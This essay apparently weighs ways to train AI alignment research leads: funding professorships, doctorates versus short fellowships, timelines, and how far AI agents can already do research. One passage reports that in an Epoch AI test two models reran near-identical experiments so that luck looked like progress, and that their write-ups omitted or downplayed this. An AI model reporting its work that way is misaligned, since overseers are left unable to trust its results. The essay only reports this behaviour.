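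One way to keep graduates in the field is to pay for a postdoc or a first research job. If two years of support cost $300,000 and went only to people who would otherwise have left, each lead would cost about $1 million ($300,000 ÷ 0.30). In practice, the funder can't tell who would have left. If four out of five recipients would have stayed anyway, the cost per lead rises to $5 million. A funder could reduce this waste by focusing on graduates with an offer from outside the field, although applicants would soon start mentioning such offers to improve their chances of funding.

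Better retention could raise the total only from 51 leads to 79, even if everyone stayed, whereas the number of professors could in principle double or triple.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Cost of one extra lead | First graduates affected | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowing professorships | $7.3 million in the first decade, $1.5 million over 30 years, plus students | after six years or more | large, if departments have vacancies |
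| Start-up money for new professors | $1.5–2.9 million, plus most student costs | after six years or more | the same vacancies |
| Persuading established professors | about $0.9–1.4 million | after about three years | thousands of computing professors |
| Groups of nine instead of six | about $7.6 million | after about six years | limited by the professor's time |
| Fellowships | $4.7–9.3 million | after about six years | professors with time but no money |
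| Outside supervisors | about 5,100 hours of a senior researcher's time | after one or two years | limited by the number of senior researchers |
| Keeping graduates | $1–5 million | this year's | retention can't exceed 100% |

These costs depend on invented success rates as well as real prices, so differences of less than twofold mean little. The ranking of persuasion is fairly robust, because it would still cost less than larger groups if only one grant in 40 worked, as long as other funders kept paying for the students.

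The main constraint may be a shortage of people to evaluate grants, not of money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but who depend on a tiny number of people to find and check opportunities. The post was written to recruit people for those jobs at Coefficient Giving, which gives its writer a reason to stress the shortage. If the post is right, endowing a professorship looks better than its price suggests, because one decision lasts for decades. Small grants to persuade professors look worse, because someone has to assess every professor and later check what the students worked on.

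### When the field can grow by itself

Some graduates become alignment professors and train students of their own. If professors joined the field in no other way, the next generation would be:

**next generation = professors now × graduates per career × share who become alignment professors**

The number of professors grows only if the last two terms multiply to more than one. Graduates per career is the academic reproduction number, so the condition is:

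**share who become alignment professors > 1 ÷ R0**

At the Taulbee rate of nine graduates per career, the share has to exceed one in nine, or 11%. Woo and Shibayama's average of 8.41 students per supervisor puts the threshold at 12%. If an alignment professor admits one student a year for 20 years and 70% of them finish, that makes 14 graduates, and the threshold falls to 7%.

If 65% of graduates stay in the field and 14% of those become professors who can supervise doctorates, about 9% of graduates become supervisors in the field. A hundred professors who each graduate nine doctoral students (an R0 of nine) would then have about 82 successors, while a hundred with an R0 of 14 would have about 127. It is therefore unclear from this evidence whether the field could sustain itself. About 19% of graduates of the most prestigious universities become professors, which would be enough to replace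 the existing professors at either R0.

This kind of growth is slow. Over a 20-year career, a supervisor's students graduate on average about 15 years after the supervisor's appointment, and a two-year postdoc brings the gap between generations to more than 17 years. An increase of 27% per generation is only about 1.4% a year. Professors switching from other fields could easily add more than that, so the field can grow even if its own graduates don't replace their supervisors.

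The second generation contributes almost nothing in the first decade. The 25 established groups produce their first 17.5 graduates at the end of year one, and 1.6 of them become alignment professors. Those professors' own first students graduate about nine years later, at the end of year ten, which adds about one graduate within the decade. In the new professors' groups, the first students don't graduate until year six, so their own students would finish in year 15 at the earliest.

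About 24 of the decade's 263 graduates would eventually become alignment professors, but nearly all of their students would graduate in the second decade or later. Even if every future professor skipped the postdoc, their students would add only about seven graduates to the 263. The two-year postdoc is not a pessimistic assumption, since Ghaffarzadegan and Xu found that most new tenure-track professors are between 30 and 40 when hired.

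## Is a doctorate still a good way to train research leads?

A doctorate is probably still the best-tested way to learn to direct research, at least for someone who finds a good supervisor and expects alignment research to matter for another ten years. The evidence is thin, since nobody seems to have tracked how many similar people became research leads after different kinds of training. The case against a doctorate has also grown much stronger in 2026, because the degree takes about six years and AI agents have begun to do parts of a researcher's job.

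### The case for a doctorate

Gleave and colleagues make the fullest case for the doctorate, in an essay from 2024 or earlier. They argue mainly that students get frequent feedback from an experienced supervisor, but they also stress practice at choosing problems. A doctoral student can count on three to five years of funding, which is long enough to try two or more ambitious agendas that might fail, and under a hands-off supervisor can work on almost anything. Few first jobs offer that much time and freedom. Supervisors also have a selfish reason to help, since other academics judge them partly by how well their students do.

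By contrast, managers in company laboratories usually choose the research questions, and alignment nonprofits often have a fixed agenda and fairly junior staff. Gleave and colleagues don't recommend a doctorate for most people in AI safety. They think that someone who wants to be an excellent contributor will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team, and that an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

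They add that most research leads at AI companies seem to have doctorates anyway. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if 80% of a company's leads had doctorates but so did 80% of its research staff, the degree would have given nobody an advantage. Hiring rules may also explain some of the doctorates, since commenters on the essay recalled that DeepMind used to require one for its research scientists, though not for its engineers. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who started a doctorate in Germany and quit, points out that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which try to work out what is going on inside a model, have no graduate degree, though two people don't settle the question either.

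### Poor supervision

Some supervisors teach their students to do research badly. A reader who complained to Gleave about this added that some doctorates reward fraud or teach students to write obscurely. The reader thought almost any other job would prepare a student better than a doctorate under such a supervisor.

Gleave agreed that groups like this exist and advised applicants to ask a supervisor's current students hard questions before accepting a place. But he had seen plenty of people study under flawed supervisors, and most of these students became fine researchers. He admitted this might be because people who get into a doctorate tend to be able already.

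A different commenter, who has a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, estimated that students usually spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes, which is under 20 hours in a 2,000-hour working year. If that were typical, the argument from years of practice would be much weaker. But the estimate is one person's guess from another field, and a student who prepares a new idea for every weekly meeting would easily exceed it. Applicants can check a particular group by asking its students who chose their current projects.

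Doctorates are also hard on many students. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by a former student who was unhappy and unproductive by the time they quit, and who blames long projects, little structure and erratic peer review. Gleave enjoyed his own doctorate and thinks much of the strain comes from learning to lead research, whatever the setting.

### Incentives and relevance to safety

Ordinary doctorates teach students little about judging whether research is relevant to safety. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* makes a stronger complaint, that academics often judge an idea first by whether it would make a popular paper. Its writer was studying technical AI safety, so the complaint applies to this field too. People at an AI company learn immediately which safety problems are urgent, while an academic may spend years on a problem that turns out not to matter.

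Gleave and colleagues suggest making up for this outside the university, through safety conferences, shared offices and internships with safety teams. That takes extra effort, especially for students who live far from London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

Companies also distort researchers' choice of problems. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article about how safety research moved out of universities, quotes a former OpenAI employee on the company's review of papers before publication. The employee said that policy, communications and legal staff took part, and that most of the comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look. Researchers who expect a refusal may never start the project, so someone who learns to choose problems at a company may learn to avoid those that could make it look bad.

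According to Transformer, training programmes outside universities and companies depend on a small circle of funders and researchers who often know each other socially, so a few ideas can dominate. Some academics complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Peer review in computer science is slow and often poor, but it exposes students to people who don't share their group's assumptions. Future research leads probably need this exposure more than contributors do.

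### Access to models and computing

No university can train a leading model. According to the publication Transformer, doing so in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars. David Krueger, an alignment professor in Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Access varies within companies, though, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

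In a reply to a reader, *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* calls academics' lack of computing power a medium-sized problem. Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, but somebody with more computing power has to like it enough to try it on a large one. Interpretability, theory and building benchmarks are less affected.

Even so, the writer regularly dropped ideas because they would have needed too much computing. That meant fewer papers, and it also weakens the training of a future lead, because a student who screens ideas by how much computing they need gets less practice at judging them by importance.

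### Short fellowships

Research fellowships lasting a few months have become the usual way into AI safety. They pair a newcomer with an experienced researcher for a single project, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. They will produce an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, according to unpublished research. The number of different people is probably smaller, since some take more than one fellowship.

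Most graduates of the better-known programmes stay in the field. MATS reports that about 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety and that 10% have founded organisations in the field. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at 647 alumni of nine fellowships in technical research, governance and journalism, 218 of them from MATS. He also found that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He estimated that about 4.5% more worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

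Clay treats the 80% as a rough indication. He produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and judged by eye whether each job counted. His data also include only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left the field may not mention it. If half of all alumni were missing from the data, and only half of the missing alumni still worked in AI safety, the true share would be 65%.

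Neither figure shows how many alumni lead research, because both count a research engineer in a first job the same as the head of a laboratory. The lead share used in the previous section covers the ten years after a doctorate, and most of these fellows finished well under ten years ago. The closest figure to a count of leads is the 10% who founded organisations, but some founders don't direct research, and some may have had doctorates before they joined MATS.

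It is also unclear how many fellows go on to a doctorate. Clay found that 72 people (11%) took another fellowship afterwards, but he didn't count doctorates. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a late-2024 guide for people finishing such programmes, says that many of those its author met had no firm plans. It recommends that even people who doubt they want a doctorate apply, because they can turn down an offer or leave later.

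Fellowships and doctorates may therefore work better in sequence than as alternatives. A fellowship tests someone's interest before they commit years to a doctorate, and can provide the reference they need to apply. The 50 alignment professors in the previous section would admit about 50 students a year. If one fellow in 45 took one of those places, fellows would fill them all.

### Jobs and independent research

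Jobs at companies and nonprofits vary enormously as training. In the comments on the essay by Gleave and colleagues, an OpenAI employee without an undergraduate degree described getting advice from a manager and many colleagues and spending substantial time on their own research directions, but called the case unusual. Another commenter offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities. Companies could easily do so without training many more research leads, if most of the people they train carry out a manager's agenda.

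Independent researchers have the most freedom but get the least help. Gleave and colleagues think most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, much more than occasional comments on a shared document. They think working independently is less of a disadvantage in fields where experiments give quick answers. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends a doctorate over independent research for most people, even outside the top programmes, because grants for independent work have become harder to get and rarely last long.

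### Mentor hours per trainee

The table roughly estimates how much mentoring each route might give, assuming 45 working weeks a year and counting only meetings with an experienced researcher. The doctoral rows use the time budget for groups of different sizes, the fellowship row starts from a commenter's figure of 30 minutes a week, and the jobs row is a guess.

| Route | Meetings | Length | Total hours |
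|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in a group of eight | one hour a week | six years | 270 |
| Doctorate in a group of 15 | one hour every two weeks | six years | 135 |
| Short fellowship | 30–60 minutes a week | 12 weeks | 6–12 |
| Company or nonprofit job | one hour a week | six years | 270 |
| Independent research, at the recommended minimum | one hour every two weeks | six years | 135 |

Fellows may get nearly as much attention each week as doctoral students, but only for three months. In the discussion of Gleave's essay, one person suspected that many MATS mentors would happily keep mentoring fellows afterwards, but knew of no figures on how often they do.

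Doctoral students don't get more time with their supervisors than employees get with their managers, so any advantage of a doctorate has to come from what they talk about in that time. An employee whose manager spends the hour checking progress on the manager's idea learns less about choosing ideas than a student who has to defend their own.

Mentors' time is scarce, so it also matters how much of it each new lead costs. On the previous section's central assumptions, an average doctoral student stays 5.1 years and has a 13.7% chance of becoming a lead in AI safety:

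**(5.1 × 45) ÷ 0.137 ≈ 1,700 hours of meetings per lead**

A fellowship that takes nine hours of a mentor's time per fellow would need less of that time per lead than a doctorate if more than about one fellow in 190 became a lead, which is a low threshold. But the nine hours exclude the years of further guidance that fellows who become leads usually get from an employer or a doctoral supervisor.

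There isn't enough data to tell whether a doctorate is still a good way to train research leads. Programmes don't seem to publish how many hours of mentoring each trainee gets or how many trainees lead research ten years later. The best comparison would follow people who had offers from both a doctoral programme and a safety organisation, because those who chose one would be about as able at the start as those who chose the other.

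### Is there enough time?

Someone who applies in December 2026 would start in autumn 2027 and graduate in 2032 or 2033. Gleave and colleagues accept that a doctorate looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) within five years. If it is ten years away, a graduate would still have about five years to lead research. A commenter objected that "within ten years" isn't the same as "in ten years", because if AI might transform the world next year or in nine years, a student can't count on having those five years after graduating.

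The evidence for short timelines is stronger now than when they wrote. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of research at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

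Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as fast, perhaps ten times, to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. If faster research produces better models, which speed up research again, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calls the extrapolation naive, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. But someone who gives the argument even moderate weight can't treat 2033 as a safe date.

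Others think the choice depends little on timelines. They argue that forecasts of transformative AI are so uncertain that a small shift in the median date shouldn't change many plans, and that a student's fit with a particular supervisor could matter more. They add that a doctorate is closer to a junior research job than to more years of school, so students do research during the six years it takes. Critics reply that if timelines have shortened, fewer people should start doctorates, even if a very good fit can still justify one.

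A simple model shows when each side is right. Suppose that each year, with probability *p*, alignment research by people stops mattering, because AI systems do it all, someone has solved the problem or it is too late. A person could either take a job now and do research worth one unit a year, or do a six-year doctorate and produce *r* units a year as a student and *m* units a year afterwards.

Ignoring retirement, the job is worth 1 ÷ *p* units in expectation. The chance that the work still matters at graduation is (1 − *p*)⁶, so that share of the job's expected value comes after year six and the rest comes before. The two options are equally good when:

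**m = r + (1 − r) ÷ (1 − p)⁶**

| Yearly probability that the work stops mattering | Chance it still matters after six years | Break-even *m* if research as a student is worth nothing | Break-even *m* if it is worth half as much as the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 53% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 26% | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 12% | 8.5 | 4.7 |

For example, at 10% a year, a student whose research is worth half as much as the work they would do in the job has to become 1.4 times as productive as they would have been in the job. Going from 5% to 10% hardly changes the last column, so a good supervisor could easily matter more than the forecast. But going from 10% to 30% more than triples the figures in that column, and few supervisors are good enough to make up for such an increase. If progress is as fast as Cotra's extrapolation, even a fellowship starting next summer might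 be too late.

A commenter on the essay by Gleave and colleagues suggested that a doctorate could plausibly make a person's research three times as good. If so, and if research as a student is worth half as much as research in a job, the doctorate is the better choice up to a yearly probability of about 24%. If research as a student is worth nothing, the limit is about 17%. The threefold estimate may be optimistic, because people in jobs also improve over six years.

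The topic of the doctorate therefore matters a lot. A student in an alignment group can contribute to AI safety well before graduating. One commenter gave the example of Stephen Casper, who did AI safety research as a doctoral student. The column where student research has no value is a closer fit for someone who studies an unrelated subject to gain skills.

The model also omits the option of leaving early, which makes a doctorate less risky. A student who becomes convinced in 2029 that little time remains can take a job then. Someone who leaves after four years to run a safety team lowers the completion rate but still becomes a research lead, so the previous section's estimate slightly undercounts leads. Early departures can also hurt the supervisor, who loses a trained student and may hesitate to take on another applicant with the same interests.

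### What AI agents can do in research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's own researchers use AI agents. The Rundown AI reports these success rates for tasks that the agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over. Performance is also uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

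Inventing a method is harder for AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a whole-project test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each to devise a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a method from a paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain once the testers allowed for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

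Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which made lucky results look like progress, and their write-ups barely mentioned the repetition or left it out. A supervisor might point this out to a doctoral student within a week. Newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still fell short of it, which suggests that they also had trouble carrying out a known idea. In a separate test by the AI company Prime Intellect, no agent produced a fundamentally new method.

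These results may soon be out of date. In another Epoch AI test, the best models scored 65% on the group's everyday work, which includes planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A similar attempt in February 2026 had failed every task.

### Could a professor guide more students?

Agents could save a professor time or use up more of it. In the earlier time budget, a professor could supervise eight students at two and a half hours a week each. If agents halved the time spent on reading drafts and on grant writing, each student would take a little under 1.9 hours a week, and the professor could supervise up to ten.

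But students who use agents also produce more results. If the extra results doubled the professor's reading and agents saved no time elsewhere, each student would take three and a quarter hours and the limit would drop to six students.

The burden of checking is real. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day, The Rundown AI reports, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Most errors in machine learning are harder to find than a wrong sign. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that they followed up on its output after about a third of requests. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when a request needed more expertise. (All three have ties to OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor.)

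Students can do much of the first checking themselves, so a group of six to ten seems plausible with agents, which is only slightly larger than the four to eight assumed without them.

### Will research leads still need juniors?

AI agents already compete with junior staff. In a survey of 101 people for OpenAI's study, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI. The choice was hypothetical, and people may answer differently if they have to decide which colleagues to lose.

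If organisations do hire fewer juniors, they will need fewer people to supervise them, and part of the reported shortage of research leads will disappear. They will also offer fewer jobs in which people can learn research. Doctorates would then matter more as training, because universities admit students partly to teach them, while a company has little reason to pay for a junior whose work an agent can do.

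However, students may not get the same tools. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October. At that rate, 34 days of agents would cost as much as a year of a professor's grant funding for one MIT student. Most of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at busy times, so they also got practice at dividing up work and judging the results, which is part of a research lead's job. A student with one or two cheap agents would get less of this practice.

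### Is judgement becoming more valuable?

As experiments become easier to run, the quality of research depends more on which experiments people choose. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees at OpenAI still criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the GPT-6 Astra model. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask AI to suggest broad directions but typically supply the specific research question themselves. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable.

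There are signs that this advantage won't last. OpenAI's researchers said its coding agent had helped to generate key ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said people make under 10% of directional decisions. That figure is hard to interpret, because a few large decisions can matter more than hundreds of small ones. Still, a student starting in 2027 needs human judgement to be valuable in 2033, and agents' success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

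AI may take over predicting whether an experiment will work before it takes over judging whether a result makes AI safer. Developers can train a model to predict experiments by checking its predictions against the outcomes, but they have no similar record of which alignment ideas prevented a disaster. Even if AI systems become good at judging safety, people will probably want experts who can check their judgments, particularly in research on whether such systems can be trusted. An ordinary machine learning doctorate teaches students to predict experiments, the skill AI is more likely to take over, which is another reason to prefer a doctorate in an alignment group.

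Agents could also weaken students' training. Munger argues in *Saving Academics from Themselves* that expertise comes from the experience of doing research, and that the paper is only a relic of that experience. A student who never debugs an experiment may not learn to recognise a result that is too good to be true.

But agents could also speed up learning. If agents cut the time to test an idea from six months to three weeks, a student could test more than 80 ideas in five years instead of about ten, and would depend less on a supervisor's predictions. This would help independent researchers most, since they have the fewest people to ask. Faster testing might also allow shorter doctorates. If a doctorate took four years instead of six and the work had a 20% chance of ceasing to matter each year, the chance that it still mattered at graduation would rise from 26% to 41%.
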